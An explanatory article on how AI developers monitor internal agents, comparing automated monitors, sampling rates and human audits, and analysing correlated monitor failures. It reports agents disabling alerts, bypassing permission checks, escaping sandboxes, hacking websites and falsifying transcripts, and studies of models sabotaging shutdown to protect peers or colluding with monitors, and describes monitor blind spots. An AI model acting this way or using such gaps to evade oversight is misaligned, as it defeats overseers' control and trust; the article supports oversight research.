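# Limited human audits as an independent check on AI monitors

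## How automated monitors pass suspicious actions to human auditors

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and send messages. AI developers now use agents internally to write code, run experiments and help train the next models. The agents produce far more than people could read, so developers use an *automated monitor*, software that is often itself an AI model, to read the agents' actions and rate how suspicious they are. Later, in a *human audit*, an expert examines one recorded action or session and decides whether it was harmful. The *audit budget*, the number of human audits that experts can do in a given period, is far smaller than the number of actions.

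One concern is sabotage by AI agents working inside AI companies. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) called very large harm "highly plausible" if AI models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight, with the likelihood depending on the models' goals and how closely they were monitored. It rated the risk from Anthropic's models at the time as very low but not negligible, and listed internal monitoring among the reasons the risk was that low. METR, an outside research organisation, studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that those agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made such deployments highly robust, but expected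 that to change within months.

### The path of one action

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too, and it disabled security alerts. The steps below show how a developer's monitors would usually handle an action like this one, though OpenAI's own case may have gone differently.

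The agent runs its command and the alerts go silent. A logging system stores the user's instruction, the command and its result, along with the agent's written reasoning if the developer keeps it. Every later step relies on this log, so neither monitors nor auditors can review an action that was never logged. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's second Risk Report by the security blog ai.rud.is, describes such a case at Anthropic. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident from the deletion. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring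 record to confirm this.

Where there is a log, a monitor reads the new entries and gives each action a *suspicion score*, a number that rises with the monitor's estimate of how likely the action is to be harmful. Disabling a security alert should score high. The developer can pass on every action above a threshold, or rank the week's actions by score and pass on as many of the highest as its auditors can review. A lower threshold passes on more harmful actions, but also more *false alarms*, which are harmless actions that a monitor flags as suspicious. The share of flagged actions that are harmful depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all actions that are harmful. Nobody knows the base rate for agents in actual use, since measuring it is part of the purpose of monitoring.

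Most developers run flagged actions through another automated filter before sending any to people. This filter is usually slower and more expensive, and it examines more of the context around each action, such as what the user asked for, what the agent did an hour earlier, and whether the task called for the command. It discards the actions it classifies as harmless. This saves the experts a lot of reading, but it adds another point at which a harmful action can be missed.

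The remaining suspicious actions go to a human auditor. In the example of the disabled alerts, the auditor would find an instruction, a wrong but not absurd reading of it, and a command that follows from that reading. The auditor has to decide from the record whether the agent made a mistake or used the misreading as a pretext, and may decide wrongly. *Auditor sensitivity* is the probability that an auditor recognises a harmful action when given one. A developer can measure it by secretly placing known harmful examples, called *seeded test cases*, among the real cases and counting how many the auditors catch.

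The last step is usually the response, in which someone stops the agent, withdraws its credentials, turns the alerts back on and looks for other damage. Stopping the agent, at least, can be fast. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes Control Room, a central service at OpenAI. The engine that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before the model returns an answer, and Control Room refuses once there is an order to stop the task. Generation ends within 35 seconds of the decision, a delay that occurs because the engines briefly keep earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down, all requests are blocked until it is running again, a rule that OpenAI applied first to its frontier research. A monitor can order the stop without waiting for a person, so the response sometimes comes before the audit.

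### Before or after the action takes effect

Whether review comes before or after an action matters a good deal. In *review before the action*, a check stands between the agent's proposed command and the computer that would run it, and can block the command. In *review afterwards*, the monitor reads the log once the command has run. In the Slack case, a check beforehand could have kept the alerts on, while a later check could only restore them, without undoing anything that happened while they were off. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, accordingly lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate protections.

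Reviewing an action before it runs delays it, so the review has to be quick, and at the volumes involved software does almost all of it. After the action, there is time for software to read a whole session, compare it with others and pass an occasional one to a person who spends an hour on it. Almost all human audits therefore happen after the action. Researchers who study how to deploy AI models on the assumption that the models are untrustworthy have formalised this set-up, with a monitor that scores actions and a fixed budget of human audits.

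OpenAI has been shortening the delay before its monitors check what an agent has done. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the company's monitor for internal coding agents read each session after it ended and sent suspicious cases to people. By late October, for frontier training runs and internal coding traffic, the check came at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condensed its earlier work to free space in its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The company was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit. Presumably it wants a time limit because an agent can work for a long time within a single turn.

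A late check is more useful when harm unfolds slowly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for their hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its newer monitors running. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. If the replay is a fair guide, that leaves plenty of time for a person to step in. Diario TI (2026) notes that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. A live case from September is better evidence. A model in a training run found a way to the internet from an environment that should have had no access. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. But an agent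 can delete a database in a few seconds, too quickly for a later review to prevent it.

OpenAI has another reason to let its monitors lag behind training. If a flag lowered a model's reward, the model might learn to hide its misconduct rather than stop it, so the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the flagged sample in training.

### Two systems in use

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) sets out the most elaborate monitoring system that any developer has publicly described. Misalignment here means conduct that departs from what the company intends, such as deceiving a user, acting without authorisation or manipulating an evaluation. The system has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. The early layers process a lot of material with little computing power, and the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases.

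Layer 0 consists of *activation probes*, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. It also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. According to Diario TI, it does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

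If the probes are completely blind to a kind of misconduct, the 5% sample still gives each instance a one-in-twenty chance of reaching Layer 1. A single instance will probably be missed, but after 45 instances, the chance that at least one has reached Layer 1 is about 90%. The sample is therefore better suited to finding recurring blind spots in the probes than to catching isolated incidents. However, Layer 1 is also an automated monitor, and if it has the same blind spot, it will miss the misconduct too. OpenAI separately lists audits of current internal traffic among its ways of evaluating the system.

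Two workloads skip Layer 0 and go directly to Layer 1: frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that the probes flag too much in these workloads or that OpenAI does not want to depend on them there. Either way, a more expensive check is applied to all of this traffic, not just a selection.

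Layer 1 is an AI model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. If it flags something, the case moves to Layer 2, an investigative agent that can read the agent's full history, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment to test its findings. Layer 2 includes security investigators, which look for incidents that need someone to intervene, and alignment investigators, which look for behaviour that researchers may want to study even if it poses no immediate danger. For sensitive workloads, Layer 3 then compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs and system telemetry, before deciding whether to alert a person. This comparison seems especially valuable because a network log does not depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

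When paging is on, high-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training staff within 15 minutes. Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for frontier training. Alerts from other workloads wait for working hours, and paging is currently off for internal Codex traffic, even though that traffic gets the closer automated reading from the start. OpenAI says it is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

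The automated monitors have broad *coverage*, meaning that they examine a large share of all actions. OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it released in September. Coverage had larger gaps before the expansion, and the Hugging Face incident began in evaluations where no misalignment monitor was active. OpenAI runs an adapted version of the system for outside customers, which can pause a conversation but does not routinely pass cases to human reviewers.

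Anthropic has taken a different route and reads samples. It published its August Risk Report on the 14th of that month, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Two of the company's own models serve as monitors over its internal traffic, and both work *offline*, which is to say afterwards, from the logs. One reads only what the agent's model produced. The other also reads the prompt that led to it. ai.rud.is gives the rates:

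| Internal traffic | Monitor | What it reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent programs | Opus 4.6 | Output only | 100% |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding-agent programs | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
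| Everything else | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The rate in the top row is 5,000 times the rate in the bottom row. At 0.2%, if the draws are independent, an agent could produce about 350 outputs before the chance that the monitor had read at least one of them reached one half. Some of this difference is sensible triage, since the top row holds the traffic in which agents do most of their visible reasoning. Anthropic also estimates that the fuller monitor reads roughly half of the text from its agent programs at some point. The low rates still leave a real risk that harmful outputs go unread. A post on ai.rud.is places all of the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating in the 0.2% row, but it also attributes the change mainly to tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, and it is not obvious how to reconcile the two statements.

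A second automated stage filters out false alarms and passes on about 50 trajectories a week, which researchers at Anthropic then review by hand. A *trajectory* is the full record of an agent's steps on a task, so 50 trajectories may contain thousands of actions. Fifty a week is still a small number for a company whose agents run around the clock. It is also the clearest figure any large developer has given for how many flagged trajectories people review.

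Problems can sit in the logs for a long time without turning up among those 50. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an evaluation at Anthropic in which models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. Routine monitoring had not led anyone to look at the existing data, which is perhaps the best single argument for asking how a developer picks what its experts read.

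AI developers also filter in stages outside agent monitoring, starting with the checks that take the least compute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both described systems that run probes on everything and send the doubtful cases to a language model, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). Those systems guard against users who want help with weapons or cyberattacks, not against a model that misbehaves on its own.

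These sources give no figure for how often a harmful action reaches a human auditor. OpenAI's October post gives no detection rates for its monitors, and Anthropic's 50 trajectories measure the auditors' workload. Readers can't tell from either set of numbers how well the developer's monitors work.

### An invented example

Round numbers make the choice easier to think about. The following ones are invented, and they describe no real company.

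A developer's agents take 100,000 actions a week. A monitor reads all of them and gives each a suspicion score, so the monitor's coverage is 100%. The developer's experts can audit 200 actions a week, so human coverage is 0.2%. If an audit takes an hour, that is full-time work for five people. Auditors recognise half of the harmful actions they review, so their sensitivity is 50%. When the monitor is working, it places a harmful action among the week's 200 highest scores 70% of the time.

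The last two numbers concern different failures. In the other 30% of cases, the harmful action is among the 99,800 lower scores, which auditors working down from the top won't reach. The 50% applies only when an auditor reviews the harmful action. A better monitor would raise the 70% but not the 50%. The example doesn't specify the base rate, and it assumes that every action has a score, whereas much of the traffic in Anthropic's table has none.

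The developer can choose which actions to audit in two ways. A *targeted audit* examines an action chosen for its high suspicion score, while a *random audit* examines an action chosen by chance, regardless of its score. As long as the 70% holds, targeted audits seem like the obvious use of scarce experts, and in the pipelines at both OpenAI and Anthropic, people review the actions that monitors flag as suspicious.

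But the 70% figure applies to a working monitor. OpenAI concedes that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures can take long observation to detect. Other monitors could cover one monitor's gap, but several checks may also miss the same harmful action more often than they would by chance, which is a *correlated failure*. One reason to take this possibility seriously is that related models may share a flaw in training data or method. Anthropic's two monitors are Claude models that watch Claude agents, and OpenAI's monitors run on its own GPT models. A shared flaw would be a *common cause*, a single fault or influence that makes several checks fail at once. Deliberate collusion between the monitors and the agent would be another.

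In the example, a common cause could give every harmful action an unremarkable score. The monitor would still rank the 100,000 actions, and the auditors would still review the top 200 and find some clumsy commands and a few false alarms. To them, the week would look much like one in which the agents had done nothing wrong. How should the developer choose which 200 actions to audit if the scores may be wrong in the same way everywhere?

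## The case for people as the independent check

If the scores are wrong everywhere in the same way, who audits the actions may matter as much as which 200 the developer picks. A person who reads an action with a misleadingly low score may still see that it was harmful. People are slow and expensive, and they may miss half of the harmful actions they review. The argument for human audits still holds as long as people's misses are *independent* of the monitors' misses, meaning that a person is no more likely to miss a harmful action when the monitors have missed it.

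*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that if ten AI safety techniques always fail together, using all ten protects no better than using one. A technique whose failures are largely unrelated to the others' is therefore more useful than its own reliability suggests, and researchers should often prefer it to one that fails less often but in the same cases as the rest. Human audits are an obvious candidate for such a technique.

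### Causes that monitors share

Monitors can fail together for ordinary reasons. Two models trained on similar data may both treat a certain kind of command as routine. If a developer gives them the same written list of suspicious behaviour, they may both miss behaviour that isn't on it. The monitors may also rely on the same log. When the monitor is the same model as the agent, the flaw that led the agent to take a harmful action may also lead the monitor to rate that action as harmless.

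People share fewer of these causes. An auditor did not go through the same training, and can look for evidence outside the log by asking an employee whether they authorised a command or inspecting the machine where it ran. Such evidence matters because the log can be misleading. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Software can also consult outside evidence, as OpenAI's Layer 3 does, but Layer 3 examines only the cases that earlier layers send it.

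However, people can easily lose their independence. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. An auditor who works from an AI model's summary can miss whatever the summary leaves out, and people sometimes adopt a machine's errors even with the evidence in front of them.

### Monitors that go easy on an agent

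A monitor might also recognise a harmful action and fail to report it, most simply because it is lenient towards its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias*, using four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. They showed monitors the same action either as something the monitor had done earlier in the conversation or as new material from a user. The monitors failed to report risky or incorrect actions more often when the actions appeared to be their own. Merely telling a monitor that the same model had produced the action did not create the bias.

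That last result weakens the objection to using a copy of the agent as its monitor. A separate copy that reads the log as new material should mostly avoid this bias, though it would still share the agent's other flaws. The finding is more worrying for an agent that reviews its own work as it goes. Khullar and colleagues point out that testing monitors on fixed examples, as developers often do, can make such a reviewer look more reliable than it will be in use.

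A second group of experiments tested whether models are lenient towards other models. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave a model a task, such as scoring another model's work or managing the files that stored that model, which would lead to the other model's shutdown if done faithfully. All eight models tested took steps to protect the other model without being told to, for example by introducing errors into their answers or disabling the shutdown process. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model, while Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly instead. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know what caused the behaviour.

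A monitor could be in a similar position if it had reason to think its report would get an agent shut down. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models, found the same general pattern, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. But it is not clear that the models were showing loyalty to other AI systems. The replication also tested four models with a human employee in place of the AI colleague. The employee would lose their job after a low score, and the models protected them about as much as they had protected the AI.

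The motive may not matter much for monitoring, since several monitors that are all reluctant to get a colleague removed could all be lenient with the same agent. But the reluctance varies between models. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a controlled experiment on four models, whose behaviour ranged from strategically overriding the shutdown decision, through refusal, to full compliance. A developer could therefore test for the tendency and choose monitors that lack it. All these scenarios also made clear that someone faced shutdown or dismissal, whereas a monitor that rates a single command will often lack that information. The experiments show that leniency is possible but give little evidence of how often it occurs in routine monitoring.

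Collusion would be more serious. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines it as "covert or coordinated cooperation between two or more parties" at the expense of competitors, consumers or society. In oversight, the agent and its monitors would be colluding against the developer. They might not need to exchange messages, since copies of one model could each predict that the others would let a certain kind of action pass. The paper notes that observers may struggle to detect collusion between AI systems, or to tell whether it is tacit or explicit.

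A person has no part in such an arrangement, but a developer can also try to build monitors that have no reason to join one. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes overseer agents with no stake in the other agents' reward. They would look for unusually stable patterns of behaviour or signs of hidden signalling, and send suspicious cases to people. This could remove one motive for collusion, but overseers that ran on the same underlying model as the agents could still share its blind spots.

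### What independence is worth

Even a mediocre check can be valuable if it is independent. Suppose two monitors read every action and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. A harmful action escapes only if both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time if their misses are independent.

Now suppose that a fifth of each monitor's misses come from a common cause, such as a gap in the instructions that both use. The common cause makes both monitors miss the same 2% of harmful actions. Each also misses 8% for reasons of its own, and those misses coincide by chance 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the time. Together, the monitors miss

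0.02 + 0.08² = 2.64%

of harmful actions. (This treats the two kinds of miss as slightly simpler than they are. An exact calculation gives about 2.65%.) The common cause is behind only a fifth of each monitor's misses, but it is behind about three-quarters of the misses that they share.

An independent person can reduce missed harmful actions more than a third monitor with the same flaw as the first two. Adding that monitor would lower the share missed from 2.64% to 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.05%. Further monitors of this kind could never bring it below 2%, because every one of them would miss the actions affected by the common cause. An independent person who saw every action and missed half of the harmful ones would halve the 2.64% to 1.32%. Even if that person recognised only 23% of harmful actions, they would reduce the share missed slightly more than the third monitor, which recognises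 90%.

This depends on what share of the misses have a common cause. The table shows the calculation for different shares. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, and the person still reviews everything but misses half.

| Share of each monitor's misses with a common cause | Two monitors | Three monitors | Two monitors and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| 7% | 1.56% | 0.78% | 0.78% |
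| 20% | 2.64% | 2.05% | 1.32% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.01% | 2.63% |
| 100% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 5.00% |

If the monitors' misses have no common cause, adding the third monitor is clearly better than adding a person. The two options are equally good when about 7% of misses have a common cause, and above that the person is better. The case for human audits therefore requires only a modest overlap in the monitors' misses, and researchers have already found that different AI models make some of the same errors. However, the table assumes that people's misses are completely independent of the monitors', which favors the person.

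### Cases that are hard for every check

Engineers ran into the same problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. They hoped to make a system safer by having separate teams write the same program and combining the results. Many people assumed that the programs would fail independently if the teams never spoke to each other.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this does not follow. They imagined all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. Some inputs would defeat hardly any of these programs, while others would defeat many. Call the share of programs that fail on an input its *difficulty*. For two programs chosen at random, the chance that both fail on a particular input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

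chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that comes up in use is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams worked in complete isolation. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

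Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. Both land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent. The difference arises because the same condition affects both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

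The effect can be much larger in systems that need to be extremely reliable. Eckhardt and Lee considered a system that follows the majority answer of several programs, each of which fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average. They wanted the system to fail on fewer than one input in a billion. It would need five programs if their failures were independent, but seventeen with the spread of difficulty across inputs that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable.

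An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson later supported the general point. They obtained 27 separately written versions of a program and ran each on a million test cases, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) describe in *Modelling software design diversity*. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Systems that took the majority answer of three versions were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average was a poor guide to any particular system.

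Two monitors can miss many of the same actions even if they share no fault. Suppose that 90% of harmful actions are easy to recognise and each monitor misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because each has a plausible innocent explanation, and each monitor misses 55% of those. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, but the share of harmful actions that both miss is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%, which is more than in the common-cause example. Almost all of the actions that both miss are hard ones.

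The result also raises a problem for human audits, because an action with a plausible innocent explanation may fool a person as well as the monitors. The person's misses would then not be independent of the monitors' misses, even if the person had never seen their scores.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, offered a more hopeful extension of the theory. In their model, the teams deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. An input that is hard for one method may then be easier for another. For methods A and B, the formula becomes

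chance that both fail = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. In theory, deliberately different methods can have a negative covariance, which would make the pair safer than two independent checks.

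A person and an AI model are about as different as two methods of reading a log can be. The next table adds a person to the two monitors from the example with easy and hard actions. In each row, the person sees every action and misses exactly half of the harmful ones. The rows differ only in how those misses are distributed.

| Where the person does badly | Misses among easy actions | Misses among hard actions | Monitors and person all miss |
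|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly where the monitors do | 45% | 95% | 2.98% |
| Equally everywhere | 50% | 50% | 1.63% |
| Mostly where the monitors do well | 55% | 5% | 0.28% |

By this measure, the person in the bottom row is more than ten times as useful as the person in the top row, yet both would score 50% on a test of overall sensitivity. To tell them apart, a developer would have to measure how well its auditors do on the actions its monitors miss.

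Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming the negative covariance in the bottom row for a real application. They expected the difficulties of different methods to be positively correlated in most cases, but less than perfectly, so using different methods would still help. They also warned that difference has to be weighed against quality. Two mediocre methods that fail in different places can beat two good ones that fail together, but a very different method can be so unreliable that adding it would help less than adding a second copy of the first. For human audits, this means that people's difference from the monitors counts in their favour, but the size of the benefit has to be measured.

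### Independence without coverage

So far, we have assumed that the person sees every action, but people cannot review them all. To catch what the monitors missed, auditors also have to look at actions that no monitor flagged.

The developer in the earlier example has 200 audits a week for 100,000 actions. If the experts choose actions at random and recognise half of the harmful ones they review, they have a 0.2% × 0.5 = 0.1% chance of catching any one harmful action. Adding these audits to the two monitors with a common cause lowers the share of harmful actions that go undetected from 2.64% to about 2.637%. Out of a million harmful actions, the monitors would miss 26,400, and the auditors would find about 26 of those.

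Better auditors would hardly change the figure, which would be about 2.635% even if they recognised every harmful action they saw. The main limit is how few actions people can audit, whereas a third monitor can read all of them. Auditors who miss half of the harmful actions they see would have to audit about 44,600 actions a week to do as much good as the third monitor. At an hour each, that is full-time work for more than 1,100 people, compared with five for the 200 audits. Against a single rare act, the third monitor is therefore far more useful than the independent auditors, even though it shares the other monitors' blind spot.

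Auditing whole sessions would cover more actions. If each audit covered a 50-action session, 200 audits would cover 10% of the week's actions, and auditors who still recognised half of the harmful ones would lower the 2.64% to about 2.51%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a session takes longer to read than a single action and a harmful step is easier to overlook among 49 harmless ones. As with OpenAI's 5% sample, the odds of detection improve more if an agent repeats the same kind of harmful action many times.

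## The case for auditing the highest suspicion scores

If experts can audit only 0.2% of actions, it makes sense to give them the 0.2% most likely to be harmful. At the end of the week, the developer sorts the 100,000 actions by suspicion score, and the auditors review the 200 with the highest scores. The score of the 200th action is the *implied threshold*, and the auditors review nothing that scores below it.

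This threshold moves from week to week. Suppose it is 81 out of 100 in a quiet week. If the agents then start a project full of odd-looking commands, the threshold might rise to 90, and an action with a score of 85 would no longer get an audit. The developer could instead fix the threshold at 81, but then the number of audits would depend on what the agents did. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied this problem on social media platforms, where software decides which posts people review. (In 2023, Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers.) They argue that fixed thresholds send reviewers too many posts at busy times, which causes delays, and too few at quiet times, when people could have corrected more of the software's mistakes. Under their alternative, a post goes to a person only if the expected loss from relying on the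 software exceeds the expected loss from delaying other reviews.

### Why the top of the list catches the most

Suppose that action *i* has a probability pᵢ of being harmful, and that auditors recognise a share *s* of the harmful actions they review. On average, the number of harmful actions they find is

s × (sum of pᵢ over the audited actions).

If auditors review an action with a 1% chance of being harmful and skip one with a 5% chance, swapping the two raises the expected number of harmful actions they review by 0.04. Once they are reviewing the 200 actions most likely to be harmful, no swap can raise that number further. The suspicion scores don't need to be accurate probabilities, as long as they rank the actions correctly.

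In the running example, the monitor has a 70% chance of ranking a harmful action in the top 200, and auditors have a 50% chance of recognizing it when they review it. Auditing the top 200 therefore has a 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% chance of catching a single harmful action, compared with 0.1% for 200 random audits. Targeted audits would still be five times as likely to catch it if the monitor placed only 1% of harmful actions in the top 200. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also offers some experimental support for selective review, citing a 2025 test in which targeted escalation improved detection by about 15 percent over blanket oversight, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

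In the 35% figure, all harmful actions count equally. If some are worse than others, the developer should multiply each action's probability of being harmful by the harm it would do, and rank the actions by the result. Say one agent posts a message that has a 30% chance of breaking a company rule, which would do 1 unit of harm. Another agent deletes old backups, with a 2% chance of destroying data the company needs, which would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.3 units for the message and 2 units for the deletion, so auditors should review the deletion first, even though it is much less likely to be harmful.

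Ranking by expected harm requires the monitor to get the size of small probabilities right, which is hard to check when harmful actions are rare. Suppose the monitor gives the deletion a probability of 0.1% instead of 2%. The order by probability doesn't change, but the deletion's expected harm drops to 0.1 units, which ranks it below the message.

Someone also has to decide how much worse one harm is than another. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested risk scores on 125 actions by coding agents and counted the most dangerous kind of miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With that ratio, the best policy was to send almost everything to a person. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would have favored a different policy.

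### How financial auditors rank exceptions

Financial auditors have worked on a similar problem for about 30 years. In a traditional audit, they check a few hundred records out of millions. In *continuous auditing*, software checks every record and lists the *exceptions*, records that look wrong, for people to follow up. These lists are often far too long to get through, and some researchers have suggested switching off whole groups of alarms.

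Most of these systems use fixed rules, such as flagging every payment above $50,000. The rules don't rank the payments they flag, so an auditor with 10,000 flagged payments can't tell which to check first. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding* (Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) tested scores instead, using the employment records of 131,039 people from the Swedish agency that manages government pensions. About 5% of the records (6,538) had contained a mistake about whether someone's job had ended, which the agency or an employer had later corrected.

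The researchers trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to estimate the probability that a record was wrong. They trained it on nine-tenths of the records, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every record. They then counted how many errors scored above different thresholds. The counts in the bottom two rows of the table below are calculated from the percentages they report.

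| Threshold | Records flagged | Real errors among them | Share of flagged records that are errors | Share of known errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,612 | 1,177 | 73% | 18% |
| 0.25 | about 4,900 | about 2,300 | 47% | 35% |
| 0.10 | about 17,600 | about 4,600 | 26% | 70% |

A random sample of 1,612 records would contain about 80 errors, so the ranking found almost 15 times as many. The ranking is still useful at lower scores. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 adds about 16,000 records, of which about 21% are errors. That rate is much lower than at the top of the list but still four times the rate in the whole register.

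The Swedish results also suggest that the 70% in the running example may be too high. The invented monitor places 70% of harmful actions in the top 200 while flagging only about 0.2% of harmless ones. To find 70% of the errors, the Swedish model had to flag about 10% of the correct records. When it flagged only 0.35% of the correct records, it found 18% of the errors. If a monitor ranked agents' actions no better than this, 200 targeted audits would catch a single harmful action at most 0.18 × 0.5 = 9% of the time, which is still 90 times the chance with random audits. Pension records and agents' actions are very different, so a monitor could do better or worse.

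Harmful actions are probably also much rarer than pension errors. Svanberg and colleagues advise against their method where fewer than 0.5% of records are wrong, because the model would have too few examples to learn from, and they say an organisation needs at least 1,000 labelled errors. A language model can act as a monitor without thousands of labelled cases, so this limit doesn't rule out ranking agents' actions. But a developer with only a few confirmed cases will struggle to tell how good its ranking is.

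Ranking can help even when errors are very rare. Svanberg and colleagues discuss a 2020 study by Rozario and Issa of a US county where only seven of 6,980 possible duplicate payments were real. Auditors who reviewed the 800 highest-ranked payments would have found four of the seven, while a random 800 would contain fewer than one on average. Seven errors are too few to tell how well the method would work elsewhere.

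The Swedish labels cover only errors that someone had already found, which is a more worrying limitation for AI monitoring. Svanberg and colleagues think these are a small part of the total. The 18% is therefore a share of known errors, and the model learned to look for more of the same kind. If nobody had noticed a certain kind of error, records containing it would have counted as correct in the training data.

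### Sending cases to experts with limited time

*Learning to defer* is the study of how a machine-learning system should choose which cases to hand to a person. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that a person who can take only a fixed share of the cases should get those where their advantage over the software is largest. This is also a threshold rule, but the threshold applies to the extra accuracy the person would add instead of to suspicion. In one experiment, a human annotator and an image-recognition model divided a set of noisy images to classify. Assigning images by estimated advantage consistently led to fewer errors than assigning the same shares at random.

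When a monitor is almost certain that an action is harmful, a person may add little, because software can stop the agent at once. Lykouris and Weng make a similar point about social media, where people are often most useful on borderline posts. For agents, the difference between auditing the highest scores and auditing where people add the most may be small. When harmful actions are very rare, even the 200 highest-ranked actions are mostly harmless, so human review is also most useful at the top of the list.

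A bigger difference is that Wu and colleagues assume the system learns the right answer after every case. An AI developer gets an expert's answer only for the actions its experts audit. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies this restriction. In its set-up, a language model answers questions and an expert who is always right can check some of the answers. The model attempts each question 20 times, and its confidence score is the share of attempts that agree with the answer it gives. The best policy sends a question to the expert when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the loss from using a review, including the delay it causes to later reviews.

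The confidence score was a good guide to accuracy on two sets of maths questions, and a system that took it at face value did well there. The score was nearly useless on a set of medical questions, where the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 attempts agreed. Taking the score at face value on the medical questions led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best method.

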